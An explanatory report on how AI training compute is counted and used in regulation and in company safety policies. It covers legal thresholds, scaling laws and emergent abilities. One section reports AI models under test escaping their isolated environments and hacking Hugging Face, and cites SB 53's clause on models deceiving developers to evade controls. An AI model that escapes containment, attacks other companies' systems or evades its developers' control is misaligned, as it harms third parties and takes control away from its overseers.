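A user can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each request, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this can replace, taking as their baseline the compute per request of a model whose size and training data are in the most efficient proportion. Using 100 to 1,000 times that amount typically reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue for longer, and using 100,000 to a million times the baseline reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

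If these estimates held for A, a user who paid for enough attempts could get better results from it on some tasks than from B run in the ordinary way, while A's count would remain 2.0 × 10^25. But Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind the estimates were not designed to measure such savings. Reasoning models also use much more compute per request by default, so their normal performance may already include part of the saving.

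Cost limits this kind of substitution for a product with millions of users, since every request becomes far more expensive. Cost is less of an obstacle for a criminal group that needs only one working exploit.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert the extra compute used when a model runs into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. Erben and colleagues would include it only when it forms part of the training process, since what happens after release is mostly up to other people. Their rule is more workable when a developer must produce the count in advance. The compute it leaves out is easier to account for in capability evaluations, where a tester can give the model a generous compute budget per request and record its size.

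### Who can check the figure

A developer has strong commercial reasons to keep careful records of its compute, and only the developer has the full set. In the EU, it must document the computational resources used to train a general-purpose model and, on request, give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

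The simplest check is to ask the developer for both counts, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the comparison cannot confirm the 30% accuracy that the Commission asks for. It also cannot catch a developer that invents two consistent figures.

Cloud companies could provide independent evidence when a developer rents its chips. They already hold billing and performance data, from which a regulator could calculate the most compute a customer might have used. Getting these data is harder, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own their chips or have close ties to their cloud company, and a determined developer could split a run between several suppliers.

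Regulators could also compare the reported compute with the electricity used, or investigate a model that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest. Better performance is weak evidence of false reporting, though, because a better training method can also improve performance. Whistleblowers may be more useful, since they can reveal a run that the developer never declared. Technology to log training activity on the chips was not available when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025.

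The compute figure that is easy to verify can differ from the one the rules ask for. Erben and colleagues favour hardware counts for regulation, partly because these counts reveal less about a developer's methods. But a hardware count cannot separate the operations the Commission includes from those it exempts if both ran on the same chips. To apply the exemptions, the regulator needs the details of each stage, which developers are most reluctant to share.

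When developers publish little about a model, outsiders have to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organisation makes such estimates for its public database, which covers training compute, model size and dataset size and records Epoch's confidence in each estimate. A regulator can use these estimates to decide which developer to question, but should not treat them as audited figures.

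### Reporting and comparing the size of the data

The amount of training data should be counted separately from compute, because two models trained with similar compute may have learned from very different amounts of text. The Commission's guidelines include a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. It processed more than twice as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, with nearly 300 times less compute.

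A token total can also include repeated text. Another model in the guidelines processed about 10 trillion tokens by training on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. If B's 25 trillion tokens were 12.5 trillion used twice, its compute would be the same, but it would have trained on fewer different texts than A, assuming A's 20 trillion tokens contained no repeats.

Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so the same text can produce different token counts at two companies. To compare training runs fairly, an assessor needs to know how much distinct data each run used (preferably in a common unit such as bytes of text), how many times the model trained on it, and what share of it another model generated. Images, audio and video need separate figures, since a token of video is not comparable to a token of text.

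Developers of general-purpose models in the EU have to publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template. The summary is mainly meant to make the data more transparent and to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The technical documentation that the AI Office can request is more useful for comparing B with A, because it must cover the training data as well as the compute.

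## Comparing the count with legal limits and with earlier models

An assessor who knows that model B used 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP still needs something to compare the figure with. Three comparisons are common:

- A fixed threshold is a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, above which a law applies. Developers can usually work out before training whether they will cross it.
- A multiple of an earlier model's compute shows how far the new model has moved beyond one that people have already tested.
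- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference model. It gives credit for better methods, which a plain count ignores, but it is much harder to measure.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. No model then on the market had reached that level, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP.

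The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also apply the label to a model that used less compute, and can change the threshold as algorithms and chips become more efficient.

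California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum of $100 million in compute costs and included a clause covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording, so New York no longer has a separate clause for distilled models such as B's small student. Illinois adopted the same definition in its SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three laws as enacted.

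A bipartisan U.S. House draft, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other features | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | Reporting to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
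| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | California's wording since March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same definition as California | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Would override state laws for three years | Discussion draft |
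| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Would revise SB 53 | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 | Also requires over $1 billion a year in research spending | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for these numbers. In 2023, a threshold of 10^26 separated the next generation of models from existing ones, but nobody had shown that danger began there. The case for a fixed number is mostly practical. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it must aim to make them simple to apply and to let developers know early, if possible before training, whether the law covers them. A compute threshold serves both aims well.

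### How a fixed threshold ages

As methods improve, developers need less compute to produce a given ability. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year. After t years, a developer can match what once took 10^26 FLOP with

10^26 / 3^t

If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, matching what a run at the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP could have produced in 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The order is now three years old, so 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough today, which is below even the EU's threshold.

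Over the same period, developers spend more on their largest runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a threshold meant to cover only the largest would have to rise from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. By then the two adjusted thresholds would differ by a factor of 144.

A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. It should fall each year if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but rise if the aim is to study the few most advanced models. A threshold fixed at 10^26 gradually becomes wrong for both purposes, because it covers many models that are no longer near the frontier and misses some that have the ability lawmakers feared.

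The threefold rate is only an illustration. The real rate differs between tasks, and distillation can abruptly cut the compute needed for a particular model.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross each threshold. They first projected the total compute the world will use for AI, with a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

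The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two rows are running totals, and the third counts only models released that year.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

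Kumar and Manning checked the method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within its 90% ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The growth rate is also partly a matter of judgement, because they had two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight. Their database covers only notable models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low than too high. But some of the models counted will never fall under European or American law, for instance because their developers offer them only in China.

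Even with these doubts, the number of models above a fixed threshold clearly grows faster every year, while the number near the largest run hardly changes. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan around the second number.

To apply such a moving threshold, a developer has to know how much compute its rivals used, which they often keep secret. A model could also fall outside the rules because another company had trained a larger one, even though the first model's abilities had not changed. Kumar and Manning leave open the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold, since it depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models.

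### The dispute over 10^25

In 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models are among the most capable in the world, but by this figure most of them are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Those laws may still apply to Anthropic. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. But the safety framework that a large developer must publish applies to its frontier models, so the law could cover the company without covering most of the models it sells. The result also depends on what McCandlish's figure includes, such as whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data.

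The disclosure is evidence that the threshold can miss capable models. Forecasts like Kumar and Manning's had drawn attention to the opposite problem, that a threshold can catch too many models.

Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the rule would burden smaller firms and independent developers and give an advantage to established companies, which could absorb the costs more easily. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

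That comparison is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure. A Claude model just under 10^26 would be at about ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25, and one at 3 × 10^25 would be at three times. A threshold of 10^26 or 10^27 would exclude most of the Claude models.

Sacks has a stronger point about the number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the number of models covered from 24 to 77. A training run at the lower threshold takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, although a hobbyist could not.

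How much a lower threshold would burden smaller developers depends on the rest of the law. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If a lower threshold kept this wording, someone who fine-tuned a large open model with little compute would not become a frontier developer. The $500 million revenue test would also spare start-ups the heaviest duties, but any frontier developer must report serious incidents, whatever its revenue.

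Lawmakers can therefore answer much of Sacks's objection with a test of company size, without raising the compute threshold. However, a small company exempt under that test might train a dangerous model. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

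The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. This would keep the definition from becoming outdated, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until after training and testing it.

### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily, as California's law did not require a report.

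Sources differ on why California's AI safety law didn't cover the hack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which readers could easily take to mean compute. Constantin, citing Politico, says the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the law didn't apply because of the models' stage of development.

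The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly by harm. The definition has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters and the other from loss of control of the model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which MultiState (2025) summarises as injury to at least 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk.

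KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading a developer's control, among the conduct that can make up a catastrophic risk. Under the law, such conduct must also threaten harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Hugging Face hack involved this kind of conduct and compromised another company's systems, but the reported harm was far below that scale. Only the part of the definition about deception could plausibly have applied, and the state evidently concluded that it did not.

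Even if both models had used well over 10^26 FLOP, the parts of the definition that require injury or catastrophic harm would still have excluded the incident. If they had used less, they would also have failed the compute test.

The model's stage of development explains less about why the hack wasn't reportable than OpenAI's request suggests. SB 53 already covers companies that have only begun to train a frontier model, and it requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. OpenAI also asked for the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That request makes sense only if the existing harm test was too high to cover such conduct. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have made the hack reportable.

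### California's response

Governor Newsom's administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November 2026. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The administration's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments.

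The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, to replace those that companies choose for themselves. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

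These proposals would make the choice of compute threshold less important. A baseline for every company would apply regardless of which models count as frontier models, and wider incident reporting could cover events like the Hugging Face hack even if they cause no mass casualties. Whom the heavier duties should cover remains an open question. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, counts that decision among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

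On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that take up the recommendations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, outside evaluators working inside companies, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold would then match the EU's.

SB 27's limits on AI research would apply to a company that had both trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Few of the smaller firms Sacks worries about would meet both tests. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz endorses both bills. Neither bill is law, and the Great American AI Act could override parts of them if Congress passed it as drafted.

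### Multiples of an earlier model's compute

A fixed threshold cannot show how far a model has moved beyond its predecessor. A and B both fall between 10^25 and 10^26, so the laws treat them alike. AI companies' early safety policies used multiples of an earlier model's compute to signal when to test again.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's December 2023 framework, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised evaluations at every twofold increase during training. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed to test at every sixfold increase. As a run grew from its predecessor's effective compute to ten times that amount, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests (at 2, 4 and 8 times), and the other two companies' multiples would require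 one each.

The choice of reference model matters as much as the multiple. Suppose a developer releases three successors to a model, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. None would meet a fourfold trigger if the developer compared it only with the previous release, but the third would have 4.9 times the effective compute of the original model. Anthropic avoided this problem in the 2025 version of its policy by comparing each model with the last one to be comprehensively assessed.

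All three companies based their multiples on effective compute. For two models, the ratio is

effective ratio = (C_B / C_A) × g

where C_A and C_B are their training compute and g is the gain in efficiency. To estimate g, a developer can train small models with both methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10^21, then g is 2.

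The estimate may not hold at full scale, and it depends on which test is used. B's reinforcement learning might make it four times as efficient as A in learning to code but only 1.2 times as efficient in biology. With 2.5 times the compute, B would then have 10 times A's effective compute for coding and 3 times for biology. A single figure for g would not show this difference, even though the developer might care far more about one ability than the other.

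### What companies use now

Companies have largely replaced these multiples with triggers based on what a model can do, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards do not address. It mentions distilled models with unexpectedly large gains, which a compute trigger would probably miss.

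Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and assesses later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, compares its model's test scores with those of an earlier model. If its model scores below another company's model that testers have found to be safely under a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is under the threshold too.

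Some companies continued to use compute to decide when to test their models. Naver, the South Korean internet company, planned to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold, and said that the amount of computing could indicate performance. Anthropic still had its fourfold trigger in 2025, but defined it through performance on automated tests in risky areas. It also required a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related techniques, because it had no way to convert those improvements into compute.

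Anthropic has given the fullest account of the problems with the numerical approach. Its first policy required tests to include a safety margin, so that a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested would still be below a dangerous level. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin. Its techniques could not predict the effect of a sixfold increase with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval encouraged rushed work.

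Google DeepMind gives a simpler reason for tracking capabilities, which is that a material change in what a model can do may undermine the earlier argument that its risks were acceptable.

There is probably also a practical reason. A company that has to run capability tests to estimate effective compute may as well act on the results directly, because converting them into a multiple of compute adds another source of error.

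Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for capabilities and uses and requires reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. The policy still uses effective compute to illustrate the pace of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is 9. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and the scaleup would be 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic treats such a doubling in the rate of progress as a sign of danger if it plausibly comes from AI automating AI research.

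Legal thresholds still matter to companies that no longer use compute as their own trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law, depends on them, but its Preparedness Framework does not. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so its triggers may change again.

### Models A and B compared

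For the invented models, the answer depends heavily on which comparison is used. The table leaves B's synthetic data out of the count and assumes that efficiency doubled between A and B.

| Comparison | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Above | Above |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | Below | Below |
| California AB 1, 10^25, if passed | Above | Above |
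| Within a factor of ten of a largest run of 10^27 | No | No |
| Multiple of A's compute | 1 | 2.5 |
| Multiple of A's effective compute | 1 | 5 |

B passes a fourfold trigger only if the developer measures effective compute. It would also pass OpenAI's old twofold trigger but not Google DeepMind's sixfold one. So whether B needed new tests would have depended on which of three leading companies' early rules applied, even if everyone agreed on the figures.

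Two evaluators might well disagree about whether to test B, because the answer depends on their estimate of the efficiency gain. B needs a gain of at least 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 to reach the fourfold trigger, so an evaluator who estimated 1.5 would not test it, but one who estimated 1.7 would. Including B's synthetic data raises the ratio of raw compute to 2.75 and lowers the gain needed to about 1.45.

The raw ratio is also uncertain. If each count could be wrong by the 30% that the Commission allows, the true ratio could be from 1.3 to 4.6. At the top of that range, B would pass the fourfold trigger even with no gain in efficiency. A developer can reduce this error by counting both models in the same way, since a mistake that inflates both totals by the same factor doesn't change the ratio.

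When a model is this close to the trigger, a developer that treats the trigger as a sharp boundary will often be wrong. Testing B costs much less than training it, so a ratio anywhere near the trigger is a good reason to test.

The overall ratio also doesn't show where B's extra compute went. B's pretraining used 1.7 times as much compute as A's, but its post-training used ten times as much. A developer that applied the fourfold trigger to each stage separately would notice the jump in post-training without estimating efficiency.

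## Whether larger training runs bring surprises

A many-fold increase in training compute is a reason to test model B, but it is little help in predicting what the tests will find. Researchers can forecast a larger model's average success at predicting text far more accurately than its success at particular tasks, and they have no comparable method for forecasting its behavior.

### How prediction error falls with scale

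Developers measure prediction error as the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and better predictions lower the figure.

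A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
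- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that researchers choose to fit their results. (This A and B have nothing to do with the two invented models.)

Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of Epoch AI, recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts for *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a different fit, with E = 1.82 and b = 0.37. The two versions give these losses for the pretraining of the invented models:

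| | Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 1.832 | 1.908 |
| Model B (invented) | 1.821 | 1.900 |
| Fall from A to B | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The fits' predictions of the loss differ by about 0.08, but their predictions of the drop in loss from model A to model B differ by no more than 0.003. A scaling law is therefore more reliable for comparing two runs of the same kind than for predicting the loss of either one. Even the comparison requires extrapolation, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The formula also covers only pretraining, so the comparison leaves out any effect of B's reinforcement learning.

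A fall of 0.011 in loss raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token only from 16.0% to 16.2%. With the best balance of parameters and data, each quadrupling of compute removes about 19% of the loss that remains above E, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

### Why an ability can jump when the loss does not

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and only a few of them may depend on a given ability. Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires three-digit addition. If a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045. That is less than 1/200 of the predicted fall from model A to model B, so a model could learn to add without a visible change in the loss curve.

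Scoring can also turn steady progress into a jump. Many tasks require a series of correct steps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets all k tokens right with probability p^k. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
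| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a tester counted only fully correct answers, the score would stay near zero until the model got more than 80% of tokens right, then climb steeply. Counting correct tokens instead would show gradual improvement throughout.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's loss can be predictable while its abilities are not. One example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. The paper argues that predictable loss encourages rapid development, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate the effects of releasing a model.

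Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at about 10^23. On 14 other tasks, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. The same ability could therefore appear at different amounts of compute, depending on the model's training data and design.

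In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the way answers were scored. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many edits each would need to become correct, instead of marking it right or wrong. The sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they used a larger set of problems, they found that even the small models got some completely right. They then reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. They also created apparent emergence in image-processing networks by scoring them more harshly.

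All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the early examples of sudden jumps, but the jumps still matter in practice. A criminal who wants to break into a computer gains little from an exploit that is 90% correct. If severe harm requires complete success, the all-or-nothing score tracks the danger. A score that gives partial credit is more useful for forecasting, because it can reveal progress while complete success is still rare.

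Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, including one of school mathematics, models of all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The pattern remained under a smoother score. This gives developers a reason to watch the loss during training, although the figure of 2.2 applies only to the paper's data and its way of splitting text into tokens.

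In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further problem with forecasting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. A model's score depends on whether it gives the right answer more probability than each of the listed alternatives. Better training raises the probability of the right answer fairly steadily, but it can raise or lower the probabilities of the alternatives too, so a forecaster would have to predict all of them.

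### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one of the most convincing forecasting successes. The company fitted a curve to the losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve very closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's coding ability, and recorded its predictions before training finished. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a model passes if its code works. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict the average logarithm of the pass rate, which shows progress long before a model can usually solve a problem. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows the result for one group, where the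 forecast was accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other five as nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

These forecasts depended on conditions that an outside assessor seldom has. OpenAI had a series of small models trained by the same method, and it chose a task whose score could change smoothly. It had no pass rate to extrapolate for problems that none of the small models ever solved. OpenAI acknowledged in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. It gave the example of a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

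### GPT-4.5 as a large run with a modest gain

A much larger run can also disappoint. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. The company did not publish the compute, but Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding members, suggested that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much for pretraining as GPT-4. In OpenAI's launch comparison with the smaller GPT-4o, the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 38.2% to 62.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in software, it rose only from 30.7% to 38.0%. An assessor who judged by the knowledge test alone would have overestimated the improvement in programming.

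Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 allow a broader comparison. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index, which combines the results of many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

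GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss by a clear margin and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI has found that the best models' scores on a similar index have risen by about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, GPT-4.5's 10-point gain would take about seven months, and OpenAI released it nine months after GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two indices differ, but it suggests that an exceptionally large training run did little more than keep up with the trend.

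### The acceleration in pretraining loss in 2026

The losses of OpenAI's models barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5's, and then fell sharply. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the results best if the slope changes in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

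The multiple is less certain than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, although he doubts this. The test text was small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If nobody corrected for that change, progress before 2024 might look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the multiple. But the change came too early to explain a break in 2026.

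A scaling law alone would not produce this pattern. If compute had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed, the loss would have fallen more and more slowly. Either OpenAI's training runs suddenly became much larger or its methods and data improved.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and it then solved the problem and applied all its delayed research at once. On this account, the steep slope is a company catching up, and it should not last. Anthropic's own curve gives this some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less distinctly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

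OpenAI plotted the loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead. Without knowing the compute used for each model, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of larger runs from the effect of better ones.

Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices, Epoch AI's and METR's, show no matching acceleration in early 2026. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, so progress on that skill could raise test scores while the loss stays flat. An Epoch AI analysis found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time reasoning models appeared. In that case, a change of method seems to have mattered more than a larger run.

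The loss is still informative. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A formula using only a model's loss before post-training and its release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's index. But among models with equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, someone who watched only the loss would miss about half of the progress.

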